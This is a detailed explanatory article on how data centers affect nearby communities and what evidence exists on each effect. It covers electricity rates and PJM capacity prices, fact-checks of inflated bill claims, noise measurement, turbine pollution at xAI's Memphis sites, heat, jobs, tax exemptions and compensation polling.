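Spreading fixed costs over more electricity sales lowers other customers' bills, and the other effects generally raise them. Which effects matter most depends on the state. In some states, one utility owns the power plants and the lines, and regulators set rates to cover its costs. In others, utilities buy power on a wholesale market, and when the price rises, every plant owner receives the higher price, including those whose costs haven't changed.

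### A worked example

Suppose a utility has $1 billion a year of fixed costs and sells 10 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a year, so its fixed costs are 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A new data center uses another 2 TWh a year, an average draw of about 228 MW. The table shows what happens if everyone pays the same rate, including the effect on a home with average electricity use.

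| New fixed costs per year | Sales | Fixed cost per kWh | Change in the home's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 12 TWh | 9.2 cents | Down $90 |
| $200 million | 12 TWh | 10 cents | None |
| $400 million | 12 TWh | 11.7 cents | Up $180 |
| $100 million, but the data center never opens | 10 TWh | 11 cents | Up $108 |

The break-even cost is $200 million because that is 10 cents for each new kilowatt-hour, the same as the old average. A new customer raises the average if serving it costs more than that per kilowatt-hour and lowers it if serving it costs less.

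Real utilities don't charge everyone the same rate. Industrial customers pay less per kilowatt-hour, partly because they take power at high voltage and make little use of local lines. If the data center causes $100 million of new costs and pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour toward fixed costs, it covers the costs it caused, and other customers still pay 10 cents. If it pays 4 cents, the missing $20 million is shifted to other customers. In the $400 million case, the data center would have to pay 20 cents per kilowatt-hour to keep other customers' rates from rising.

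The example also leaves out the price of energy. In the table's best case, the household saves 0.83 cents per kilowatt-hour, and an equal rise in the cost of supply would cancel that.

### Retail rates through 2024

Defenders of data centers most often cite *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025), a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle. It found that from 2019 to 2024, real electricity prices fell in the states where electricity use grew most and generally rose in states where it shrank. According to a summary by the American Public Power Association, this link was among the most stable results in the study's regressions.

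This shows that higher rates didn't accompany growth in demand in those years. It doesn't show that data centers held rates down, because the study measures all growth in electricity use. Companies may also choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, and high prices can drive industry out of a state.

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) tried to get around this problem in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, the power industry's research institute. The three researchers needed something that influences where data centers go but has no separate effect on electricity prices, and they chose the length of each state's part of the 1947 interstate highway plan. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow the interstates, and data centers tend to follow the cables. The researchers also adjusted for each state's population and economic output, since highways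 affect those too.

In their preferred estimate, which covers 2015 to 2024, a 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4%. From this estimate, they calculate that data centers cut the average residential customer's rates by 6% between 2019 and 2024. Their own results suggest that 6% is too high, because the estimate for 2019 to 2024 alone is half as large and gives a cut of a bit under 3%.

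The direction of the effect is also less certain than the statistics suggest. The 1947 highway plan doesn't change from year to year, so the method can't compare a state with itself over time. An ordinary regression that makes this comparison finds an effect close to zero. Highway mileage also reflects a state's size and terrain, which may affect the cost of its grid in ways that population and output don't capture. The study is good evidence that data centers didn't raise average residential rates much before 2025, but weaker evidence that they lowered them.

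Two studies of counties found small increases. One, by Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng, found that retail rates rose slightly on average after a county got its first data center, according to *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) by the energy consultancy E3. E3 wants more research on regional differences before anyone relies on the result.

*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) followed counties from 1995 to 2020. When one county's cumulative data center revenue grew by a factor about 2.7 times as large as another's, its electricity price increase was larger by 0.009. The paper describes this as a 0.9% difference, but it may really be 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would be much more. The average price change in the data is 0.038. As a percentage, that would be a rise of only 3.8% in 25 years, but the national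 average rose by more than half, from about 6.9 to 10.6 cents, which is close to a rise of 3.8 cents.

The effect on electricity prices nearly vanishes when Alvarez and colleagues compare only counties within the same state. But this comparison can miss real increases, because a utility usually charges the same rates throughout its territory. If a data center in one county also raises rates in the next, comparing the two will show no difference. In a revised version, Alvarez and colleagues report that the increases in electricity prices appear later than the gains in jobs.

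### Capacity costs in the PJM region

The strongest evidence of higher costs comes from PJM, which operates the grid for 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available in a future year. The winning plants all get the same price, so when supply is tight, a little more demand can raise the payment to all of them.

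PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt per day in the auction for the year starting in June 2025, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, calculates what each auction would have cost without existing and forecast data centers.

| Delivery year, from June | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Cost attributed to data centers |
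|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028–29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

The four amounts add up to $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total, the monitor's president told the trade publication Utility Dive, as BTW Media reported. Data centers still matter despite their falling share. The latest price is the maximum the rules allow, so more demand can't raise it and instead leaves the region short of plants. The auction left PJM 6.8 gigawatts below its reserve target and attracted only about 525 megawatts of new capacity, according to Utility Dive.

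Of the $6.5 billion cost for 2027–28, about $6.2 billion is for data centers that hadn't been built but might open by then, Utility Dive reported. If developers cancel many of them, customers will have paid to serve data centers that never opened.

The monitor's calculation shows only how much cheaper the auction would have been without data centers. In a tight market, removing any other group of customers of the same size would also have lowered the price. New Jersey's report also attributes the high prices to obstacles to building power plants and to uncertainty about PJM's rules, which discourages investors. Still, data centers are the new demand, and the monitor calls their growth the primary reason for the high prices.

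Not all of these billions reach household bills. PJM cautions, according to Power Magazine, that some suppliers avoid the auction price by using their own plants or long-term contracts. If households bore 40% of the $9.3 billion for 2025–26 and the region has about 27 million homes, each would pay nearly $12 a month. That is a rough upper figure for an average home, but it is in line with a New York Times report, cited by Putterman, that data centers raised a typical Ohio household's bill by at least $15 a month in the summer of 2025.

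### Why national averages and single regions disagree

The Berkeley Lab study and the PJM monitor cover different years and different costs, which is why they seem to contradict each other. The regressions on retail rates end in 2024, before the first expensive capacity year began in June 2025. *AI for AI* (2026), a paper on investment in power plants, also objects that the Berkeley Lab result comes from years when growth was modest and the grid had capacity to spare. Adding sales to a half-used system spreads its costs over more electricity, as in the first row of the worked example, but once the system is full, the utility has to build more capacity. Watten and colleagues make the same point about their own estimate, and say that a backlog of gas turbine orders, transformer shortages and tariffs on solar panels could reverse it.

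State comparisons can also miss costs that cross state lines. Maryland buys power in the same market as Virginia, so Virginia's data centers raise the price of Maryland's supply. But Maryland's utilities don't sell power to those data centers, so they can't spread their fixed costs over those sales. If supply prices rise in both states, comparing them will understate the effect. Watten and colleagues tested for effects on neighboring states, but the highway method worked too poorly there to give a clear answer. Their method also can't detect anything that raises prices in every state at once, such as the extra demand for natural gas. They expect that effect was small through 2024, when data centers accounted for about 2% of American gas use.

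Regional differences are clearer in wholesale prices. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, models the cheapest set of power plants that could have met demand in each hour from 2021 to 2025, with and without data centers. It estimates that data centers raised wholesale prices by an average of 2 to 6% nationally, and by more than 10% in a region covering Virginia and the Carolinas. In Texas, which has the second-largest concentration of data centers, the increase was under a dollar per megawatt-hour (less than 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour), probably because the state has built so many new power plants. The effect was also very small in California, though Californians had the highest retail prices in the country.

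Energy makes up about half of the retail price, so the national increase of 2 to 6% would add roughly 1 to 3% to bills. An effect that small is hard to see in national data, especially when wildfire costs raised California's average prices by almost 40% in a few years. Masley concludes in *Data centers & electricity* that data centers had not raised the average American household's bill as of 2025. That is roughly right for the national average, but someone in Ohio can learn little from it about their own bill.

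Kay and colleagues' model keeps the rest of the power system fixed, so it measures a price increase that new supply could later reduce. Watten and colleagues try to capture the plants and lines that utilities build in response to new demand. Kay and colleagues also leave out the cost of lines and the savings from spreading fixed costs, and they say the net effect of those two could go either way. If the savings are large enough, a region can have higher wholesale prices and flat retail rates for several years. This may have happened in Virginia, where data centers use more than 20% of the electricity but rates rose by about the national average through 2024.

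Forecasts depend mostly on how fast new power plants come online. Kay and colleagues estimate that wholesale prices in 2028 could be 20% higher with moderate data center growth and 50% higher if developers build every data center they have proposed and run them heavily. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 371 projects announced in Texas, totaling 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, residential costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or almost $15 a month for a home with average use. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase and transmission charges caused 32%. Allowing new gas plants near the data centers cut the increase to 0.92 cents.

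Investors may not build enough power plants, because each new plant lowers the price of the electricity their existing plants sell. In *AI for AI*'s model of the Texas grid, this effect reduces the incentive to build even while data centers keep arriving. With no new supply, the average wholesale price there would roughly double within a decade.

Projections for Virginia vary even more. Putterman cites one study projecting that data centers will raise bills by 25% there and 8% nationally by 2030, and another that puts Virginia's increase at up to 70% over a decade. *Data centers make easy targets for rising energy bills*, from AEI, a think tank skeptical of the alarm, counters that 25% is the top of a range whose middle is 7%. It adds that, according to the same research, Virginia's data centers had covered their costs so far, though this might not last if policy stays the same.

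### The 267% claim

In September 2025, Bloomberg analyzed wholesale prices at thousands of grid nodes, the points where generators and utilities trade power. At some nodes near data centers, the price in April 2025 was as much as 267% higher than in April 2020. Readers soon took this for a rise in household bills. In November, AllSides (2025) wrote that prices had risen 267% "for energy customers who live near newly constructed data centers," while promoting a brief from Gigafact, a network of newsrooms that check online claims. Senator Elizabeth Warren used the figure in a letter to technology companies that December. In June 2026 she wrote that electricity bills for people near large data centers had risen by as much as 267% over five years.

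McCullough rated that statement "Mostly False." Warren's office pointed to stories by CBS News and Fortune that had made the same mistake. The wholesale price affects only the supply part of a bill. If supply were 30 to 50% of the bill and all of it rose by 267%, the bill would rise by 80 to 134%. Even that estimate assumes the utility buys all its power at one node's price, but most utilities buy from many places and under long contracts. The comparison also starts in April 2020, when wholesale prices were unusually low because the first pandemic lockdowns had cut demand and natural gas was cheap.

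Between March 2021 and March 2026, the average residential electricity price rose 94% in Washington, D.C., 74% in Maryland and 58% in New York, compared with about 42% nationally. Data centers explain part of the increase in the PJM region. But prices also rose 73% in Maine, which isn't a major data center state, so a large increase alone isn't evidence that data centers caused it.

Florida candidate James Fishback also gave an inflated figure, saying that data centers drive up bills by 30 or 40%. Putterman found no public data showing an increase that large anywhere, though some projections come close, and rated the statement, together with Fishback's water figure, "Half True." The true number is hard to establish because utilities and state commissions often keep the rates that data centers pay confidential, according to Ari Peskoe, director of Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative. This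 secrecy makes exaggerated claims harder to correct and prevents companies from proving that they pay enough.

### How much people would pay

The January 2026 poll, which Public First conducted for Politico and its energy publication E&E News, asked people who were open to a local data center whether they would still support it if it raised their bills. At $10 more a month, support halved. At $25, support was 39%, and 48% of those originally open to the project said they would oppose it. At $50, opposition reached almost 60%. The poll surveyed 2,093 adults before most of the swing against data centers, so the starting level of support would be lower now.

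People in some regions already face, or may face, increases close to those amounts. The Ohio figure of $15 a month and the modeled increase in Texas both fall between $10 and $25. But the question's premise, that the bill depends on the local project, is only partly true. If a town in the PJM region rejects a data center and the developer builds it two counties away, the effect on the regional capacity price is about the same. A town can keep out noise by refusing a project, but it can do little about regional power prices, which are a matter for state regulators and the grid operator.

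### Making data centers pay their own way

State regulators' main tool is the large-load tariff, a separate set of prices and contract terms for customers above a certain size. It typically requires a minimum bill, so that a data center pays for much of the capacity it reserved even if it uses less. It may also require a long contract, a deposit, and a fee for leaving early. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have pursued such commitments, according to Watten and colleagues. These terms address the last row of the worked example's table, where the utility spends $100 million a year on a data center that never opens. A minimum bill of that amount would fully protect the other customers, as long as the company could pay it.

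A tariff can still leave some costs with other customers. In 2025, the Wisconsin utility We Energies proposed one that offered very large customers several options, including one under which a data center would pay 75% of the cost of a gas plant built to serve it. Other customers would pay the remaining 25% and receive the plant's earnings from selling energy. At the hypothetical utility, a quarter of $400 million in new costs would add one cent per kilowatt-hour to everyone else's rate unless those earnings covered it. The result for households would depend on energy prices over the life of the plant, and they would bear the risk.

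Tariffs also don't control wholesale markets. A data center can pay for its own substation, lines and electricity and still push up the price that everyone else pays for supply. Kay and colleagues estimate that data centers transferred $12.6 billion from buyers of power to its producers between 2021 and 2025, on top of the extra cost of generating it. No utility would bill a data center for that transfer. Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida, said that a new state law would prevent data centers from raising electric bills, but WLRN's *Donalds says FL law will prevent electric bill hikes from data centers* (2026), a fact-check written with PolitiFact, found that this isn't guaranteed.

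PJM's market monitor wants new data centers either to bring their own power plants or to have the grid operator buy capacity for them separately, under 15-year contracts. This would keep their demand out of the auction that sets everyone else's price. It would work only if the plants were new, because a data center that signs a contract with an existing plant takes that plant's capacity away from other customers.

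Microsoft said it would not let its data centers raise electricity rates, and in March 2026 seven large technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Climate Power's *FACT CHECK* called the pledge an empty promise because companies choose whether to follow it. Climate Power campaigns against the administration's energy policy, but it is right that households cannot enforce a voluntary pledge.

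The pledge would become binding if its terms went into a tariff or contract that a state commission approves and can enforce. The terms would have to state which costs the company covers, including new plants and transmission as well as its own grid connection, and what it owes if it cancels or uses less power than it requested. They would also have to be public, so that consumer advocates could check whether the payments cover the costs. To protect people from higher capacity prices, the company would need to add as much new supply as it uses at peak, or agree to cut its demand when supply is short. Cutting demand in a heat wave is harder for a site that relies on dry cooling.

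## Land, noise, air pollution and what the town gets in return

A data center's fans, exhaust and waste heat mainly affect the people who live near it. Most of these effects fade within a mile, though some air pollution travels much farther. They may matter more to people than their electricity bills do. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports polling in which the biggest question for many Americans was what a data center might do to life in their community.

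### Farmland and scale

A large data center campus takes land out of farming for decades, possibly permanently. Project Jupiter in New Mexico covers 1,400 acres, and the Federation of American Scientists describes a 2,614-acre data center zone in Frederick County, Maryland, which is about four square miles. *Rural Americans are Concerned About the Impact of Data Centers* (White, Low and colleagues, 2026) lists the loss of farmland among the public's worries.

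A thousand data center campuses of 2,000 acres each would cover 2 million acres, about 0.2% of the country's roughly 880 million acres of farmland. That is too little to threaten the food supply, but a farmer who rents a field can still lose it when the owner sells.

*The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) analyzes a commercial list of 5,105 data center campuses, including announced ones. Campuses that opened between 2010 and 2023 average 21 MW, while those opening between 2024 and 2030 average about 100 MW. Planned sites are in census tracts with about one-fifth the population density of tracts with no data center. Fewer people will live beside each new site, but the sites will be larger and in places that were quieter to begin with.

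A data center takes farmland only on its own site, but people can see it from farther away, and its power lines extend beyond the site. Some local governments require developers to restore the land when a data center closes. Several people interviewed by the Federation of American Scientists didn't know of any data center that had closed, so it is unclear how well these requirements will work.

### Noise, and why decibel limits can miss a hum

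Data centers' cooling fans and chillers make noise day and night, and diesel generators add to it when they run. The Environmental and Energy Study Institute (EESI) reports that data centers emit both high- and low-frequency sound, and that the low frequencies are hard to measure with an ordinary decibel meter.

Most local noise limits use A-weighted decibels (dBA), which discount low-pitched sound because the ear is less sensitive to it. C-weighted decibels (dBC) discount it much less. Nelson Acoustical (2025), a consultant to Prince William County, Virginia, found a continuous 55-hertz tone, about the pitch of a bass guitar's open A string, near homes in Great Oaks. The tone averaged 51 decibels outdoors. A typical house blocks about 12 decibels at that pitch, which leaves 39 indoors. That is only 14 dBA, but the consultant thought the tone was likely audible inside.

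By the same conversion, the outdoor tone counts as about 26 dBA. A draft ordinance from the City of Linn Valley would allow 55 dBA by day and 45 at night, measured at the nearest home, so the tone could continue all night at 19 decibels below the night limit. The international standard for hearing puts the threshold at that pitch at about 41 decibels for an average young adult, so some people in a quiet bedroom would hear a 39-decibel tone and others would not. An open window would make it easier to hear.

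Switching to dBC creates a different problem, because traffic also produces low-frequency sound. At Great Oaks, Nelson Acoustical attributed to data centers an increase of 2 to 4 decibels over the traffic background. In a later comparison, the highest nighttime dBC reading came from a street with only traffic noise. A useful limit therefore has to cover narrow frequency bands, so that inspectors can distinguish the hum from traffic. Prince William County is moving to C-weighted and band-by-band limits, according to the real estate brokerage Kidder Mathews.

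In open air, sound from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A fan that measures 50 dBA at 500 feet would measure about 44 at 1,000 feet and 38 at 2,000. Air also absorbs high-pitched sound but very little of the low tones, so the hum remains at a distance. Nelson Acoustical found that data center noise was easier to distinguish from traffic at greater distances, probably because the roof's edges shield the closest homes.

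Distance also explains the viral claim that data centers produce 96 decibels around the clock. The City of Linn Valley's *Noise & Infrasound* notes that a decibel number is of little use for judging a community's exposure without the distance and the scale. A machine that measures 96 decibels at three feet would measure about 46 at 1,000 feet. But a hundred such machines would be about 20 decibels louder than one, so the number of fans matters too.

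Whether a developer's noise forecast is acceptable can depend on the limit applied. Justified DataPower's *Raylan Data Center Noise Summary Report* (2026) predicts 45 to 49 dBA at four places near a proposed Kentucky site under full load and calls these levels acceptable under a federal guideline. Three of the four would exceed Linn Valley's proposed night limit.

The evidence that data center noise harms health is weaker than the evidence that people can hear it. Some opponents blame infrasound, which is too low-pitched for people to hear. *Should Limit Values Be Set for Infrasound Caused by Wind Turbines?*, a research review, found no direct threat to health and found that reported symptoms were associated with annoyance and with a belief that turbines were hazardous. Data centers are different machines, so the comparison is only suggestive. BGR's *How Far Away Can You Hear AI Data Centers?*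 concludes that research hasn't settled whether low-frequency noise in general causes harm. Residents kept awake by a hum still have a reasonable grievance, even if it never makes them ill.

### Diesel generators and gas turbines

Large data centers keep diesel generators for power cuts and test them regularly. Federal limits allow a common type of large emergency generator to emit 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel per kilowatt-hour. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog. At that limit, 100 MW of generators running 20 hours a year for tests would emit about 14 tons, and a one-day blackout would add about 17 tons. The yearly total is modest, but a blackout is most likely in a heat wave, when smog is often already high. The cleanest generators emit about a tenth as much.

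Gas turbines that run all the time are a much larger source of pollution. The best-documented case is in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI built two data centers called Colossus for its chatbot, Grok. In 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights group, and the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, accused xAI of running 26 turbines at the first site without permits. The turbines had reportedly emitted more than 1,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, according to Environmental Health News' *Elon Musk's xAI faces lawsuit over unpermitted gas turbines*. xAI said at the time that the turbines were temporary and complied with all applicable laws.

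For the second site, xAI installed 27 turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. They can generate 495 MW and could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026). Earthjustice, which also represents the NAACP, says the plant could emit up to 180 tons of fine particles a year and is near homes, schools and churches.

The legal dispute is about whether the turbines count as mobile equipment, which the Clean Air Act partly exempts. A lawyer at the center told DeSoto County News that the exemption usually covers much smaller machines, such as a generator towed behind a car. The law defines a stationary turbine as one that isn't self-propelled or meant to move while operating, and turbines that power a data center stay in one place while they run. The Environmental Protection Agency ruled that such turbines need permits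 before they can operate. Earthjustice cites thermal drone footage from the news organization Floodlight that shows turbines running nearly two weeks later.

Mississippi regulators approved a permit for 41 turbines on March 10, 2026, three weeks after a contentious hearing, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The center appealed in April, arguing that the permit relied on faulty data. Days later the NAACP sued over the 27 turbines xAI had already installed, seeking up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). xAI did not immediately comment on the suit.

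The case that xAI ran turbines without the permits it needed looks strong. It is much less clear how much pollution residents breathed, because the 1,700 tons are what the plant could emit in a year, and nobody measured its actual emissions. Two days of air tests for the City of Memphis in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of ten pollutants, but the tests did not cover ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Ozone forms over hours as the wind carries nitrogen oxides away, so it affects the whole metropolitan area more than the streets nearest the plant.

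If the 1,700-ton figure is based on running at full power all year, the turbines would emit about 0.8 pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour. That is roughly ten times the rate of a new gas plant with catalytic pollution controls, so a strict permit could prevent most of these emissions.

Data centers that use grid power also cause air pollution, but the people near the power plants breathe most of it. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues estimate that this pollution causes $4.9 million in damage a year for an average data center opening between 2024 and 2030, up from $1.2 million for those opened between 2010 and 2023. Almost all of the projected growth in total damage comes from how much electricity the industry will use, and very little from where it builds.

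### Do data centers warm their surroundings?

In March 2026, Andrea Marinoni of the University of Cambridge and colleagues released a preprint describing a "data heat island effect." Fortune reported that the preprint found land near data centers warmed by an average of 2°C (3.6°F), and in some cases by 9°C. The effect extended 6.2 miles and reached up to 343 million people.

The temperatures came from satellites, which measure how hot the ground, roofs and roads are. The heat people feel depends on the air, humidity, sun and wind, as *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) explains. A roof or parking lot in the sun can easily be 20°C hotter than grass. Masley calculates that replacing about six acres of grass with roof and pavement would raise the average temperature of one 500-meter satellite pixel by 2°C, even if the remaining grass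 stayed the same temperature.

Masley also tested whether waste heat could explain the result. If all the heat from a 100 MW site went into the ground within a mile, which is impossible, each square meter would receive about 12.5 watts. That isn't enough to produce the warming in the preprint, because a surface 1.5°C warmer than normal loses at least 15 extra watts per square meter. Judge (2026) reports in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* that most of the data centers in the study were also far smaller, at around 10 to 20 MW. Judge writes for the Uptime Institute, which serves the industry, but the objection doesn't depend on trusting the industry.

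In the preprint, the temperature jumps when a data center opens. This is odd because construction should have warmed the satellite reading earlier, and waste heat should have increased gradually as servers arrived. Masley admits having no good explanation, though inaccurate opening dates might account for some of the discrepancy.

Researchers at Arizona State University have better evidence of a smaller effect. Between June and October 2025, they drove cars with fast temperature sensors around four data centers of 36 to 169 MW near Phoenix, measuring upwind and downwind air at the same time. The downwind air was 1.3 to 1.6°F warmer on average and up to 4°F warmer at most, according to ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). They could detect the difference up to a third of a mile away.

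Warming of that size is plausible. If a 7 mph wind mixed the heat from 100 MW into a stream of air 500 meters wide and 50 meters deep, the air would warm by about 1.1°C (2°F). Masley's calculation gives almost no warming because it considers the ground in every direction, while the wind carries the heat through the air in one direction.

The study covers four sites in one hot city, and it doesn't compare them with warehouses, whose roofs and parking lots would also warm the air. The sites mostly use air cooling, which releases nearly all the heat as hot air, so a town that asks for a data center that uses no water may get a warmer neighborhood.

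### House prices

Nobody seems to have good evidence on prices for the homes most affected by data centers. Bahar and Wright of the Brookings Institution compared counties that got their first large data center with similar counties that didn't, and found no significant effect on home prices, according to *Plan of Record*, a research outline from the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER).

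County average home values show little about losses near a data center. A circle with a half-mile radius covers about 0.8 square miles, or 0.16% of a 500-square-mile county. If homes were spread evenly and every home in the circle lost 10% of its value, the county average would fall by less than 0.02%. The Federation of American Scientists advises local governments to consider losses on nearby homes when they negotiate, but it studied only the value of the data centers themselves.

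A better test would compare home sale prices at different distances from each data center, before and after it was announced. Until someone does that for hyperscale sites, there is little support for promising that prices won't fall or for warning of a specific loss.

### Jobs

Data centers take far more workers to build than to run. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot building needs about 1,500 construction workers at the peak and about 50 permanent staff. A hyperscale campus may have 100 to 200 permanent staff, and its construction can last for years.

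The county studies find larger gains than these payrolls suggest. Bahar and Wright estimate that a county's first large data center raises private employment by 4 to 5% and wages by 3 to 4%. In a county with 100,000 private jobs, that is at least 4,000 more jobs, or 20 times the staff of a large campus. Construction, suppliers and later data centers could account for some of the difference. But companies may also pick counties that were already about to grow, and the comparison can only partly rule that out.

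A study summarized in Athens Independent's *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers* found that growth and jobs increased most in urban, developed economies. In Webull's account of what appears to be the same research, rural counties saw little job or wage growth because the sites relied on outside contractors and suppliers. Two-thirds of planned data centers are in rural areas, so the next host communities will probably gain less, on average, than existing ones have.

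### Loudoun County, Illinois and the tax exemptions

Data centers create few permanent jobs, so the main return to a host community is usually tax revenue. Loudoun County, Virginia, the standard example, has more than 25 million square feet of data centers in operation, and they provide about half of its tax revenue, according to the blog post *How to Rebrand Data Centers*. The Spokesman-Review reports that such revenue has helped Virginia localities keep property taxes down and schools well funded.

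Loudoun can collect this much because it taxes the computers inside each building every year as business property. Virginia's exemption applies to a different tax, the sales tax on the equipment. It cost the state about $1.6 billion in 2025, or $1.9 billion with the local share, according to Good Jobs First, a group critical of business subsidies, whose figures AIER cites. So taxpayers across Virginia bore the lost revenue, while most of the property tax went to Loudoun and a few other counties.

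The same group's figures for Illinois are much worse. Companies invested $5.4 billion and created 339 jobs there. Subsidies cost about $1.4 million per job, or roughly $475 million in total. These figures leave out the property taxes that local governments collected.

The cost of an exemption also depends on how many companies would have come without it. The economist Timothy Bartik, whose estimates AIER cites, finds that incentives change about 12% of business location decisions (range 2 to 25%). At 12%, Illinois paid almost $12 million for each job it would not otherwise have gained. Data centers may respond more than other businesses because they buy so much taxable equipment. Virginia's auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment would not have come without the exemption. At that rate, Illinois paid about $1.6 million per additional job.

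Defenders of data centers also cite Loudoun's wealth. When the activist David Hogg said companies should prove the benefits by building in the richest places first, the Washington Examiner's *The data center panic is winning while China cheers* (2026) replied that Loudoun is both the richest county in America and the one with the most data centers. This is a fair answer to Hogg, and Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues also find that data centers aren't systematically located in poorer or less white communities.

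Loudoun County's tax revenue is much better evidence for the data center industry than its household incomes, because the county was already rich when the industry there was young. It is a suburb of Washington, and the 2000 census ranked it among the three richest US counties by household income. AOL's arrival in 1997 had also left it with an unusually dense fiber network. A rural county can't copy those advantages, but it can copy the way Loudoun taxes computers if state law allows it.

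Data centers have lost public support despite the revenue they bring. Support for Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers fell from 61% in 2023 to 26% in the latest poll cited in Stand.earth's *Virginia residents sour on data centers, according to several recent polls*. Zhang and Siddiki write in *Data centers' neighbors weigh in on how to manage them* that people in northern Virginia are resisting new data centers after living near existing ones for many years.

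### The fairness argument

Many objections to data centers rest on an argument about fairness that doesn't require any of the exaggerated claims:

1. A data center imposes noise, heat, lost farmland and sometimes dirty air on the people who live near it.
2. Most of its benefits go to people elsewhere, such as the company's shareholders and users.
3. People may refuse a burden that mainly benefits others, unless they get fair compensation.
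4. So the neighbors may refuse the data center.

Opponents' complaints about land, noise and air pollution are true for homes within roughly half a mile of a badly designed data center, but much weaker for a quiet building in an industrial park. Whether the town gets too little in return depends mostly on the tax deal. That complaint is true of a rural county that gave up most of the tax revenue, but not of Loudoun County, Virginia.

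Americans largely believe that the benefits of data centers go elsewhere. Cole (2026), in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*, describes an experiment in which the University of Virginia randomly assigned 809 adults to judge a data center, a warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill within 10 miles of home. Data centers ranked lowest for expected benefits to the town. They were also the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance, from the neighborhood to the state to the country. A third of the people judging a warehouse mentioned jobs without prompting, all of them favorably. Among those judging a data center, 15% mentioned jobs, and a fifth of that group was skeptical.

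However, every town uses services that run in someone else's data center. Its bank, hospital and schools depend on them, as do residents who use Facebook to organize against data centers. If every town refused on these grounds, there would be nowhere to host these services, so a town that refuses relies on other towns to accept data centers.

This objection is strong against a ban on data centers throughout a county that has suitable industrial land, but weak against refusing a site beside homes, because using a service doesn't oblige anyone to host it wherever the company prefers. Towns that use steel don't all host steel mills. They pay for the steel, and the mill town gets wages and taxes. By the same logic, a community that hosts a data center should get enough to make the site worth accepting.

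Opponents can also say that they use banks but never asked for AI. ITIF's poll with Public First found majority support for data centers that serve banking or streaming and less support for those that train AI. But a town would have trouble writing that distinction into a permit, since the same campus can do both kinds of work and its tenants can change.

### What compensation people want

In the University of Virginia's June 2026 survey, the median non-supporter wanted a one-time tax rebate of $10,000 for every resident. The amount rose with income, from $10,000 for households earning under $75,000 to $25,000 for those earning up to $150,000 and $50,000 for those earning more. Paying $10,000 to everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million.

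That is 2.4% of the cost of a $10 billion campus like the one the industry group NetChoice says Amazon is building in Montgomery County, Missouri. The same payment would make no sense for a $250 million data center, because it would nearly double the cost. A company might also win a majority by offering less than the median. About 82% of the respondents weren't supporters, so winning over half of them at $10,000 would bring total support to about 59%. People's answers to a hypothetical offer may not match how they would vote, and a real campaign would harden some people's opposition.

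Existing deals are far smaller. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, negotiated $20 million for a foundation and a clean energy fund, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That is about $350 for each of the city's 58,000 residents. The federation also warns that a town can lose money if the payment comes with a tax abatement. A company that saves $90 a year for ten years should pay at least $900 in return.

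One of NetChoice's examples is Amazon's commitment of "more than $15 million in direct annual payments" to schools in Marysville, Ohio, for 15 years. Marysville's agreement is under a state program that exempts new buildings from property tax, so the payments may partly replace taxes the schools would otherwise have received.

The university's second compensation study, described in the UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), tested which local investments people would prefer. It was a randomized experiment with four conditions that measured opinion before and after. This design is better than asking people what they want because it can show whether an offer changes their minds.

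Ordinary polls suggest that many kinds of offer would increase support, but they show little difference between them. In a survey by the public relations firm Narrative Strategies (2026), 65% of voters said they would be more supportive of a project with local hiring, 65% with money for infrastructure, 64% with help on electricity costs and 61% with funding for schools and services. The pollster David Shor found a much larger effect from a 10% cut in property taxes, which raised support from 31% to 59%. But the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, objects that Shor had little basis for the 10% figure. When asked, Shor cited Loudoun County, where data centers bring in far more revenue than most towns could expect.

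Companies can also reduce the harm. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide moratoriums softened when AI companies committed to paying the related electricity costs and reducing the local environmental impact. For the nearest homes, reducing the impact could mean quieter fans, a larger setback and pollution controls on any turbines.

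## Secrecy, consent and trust

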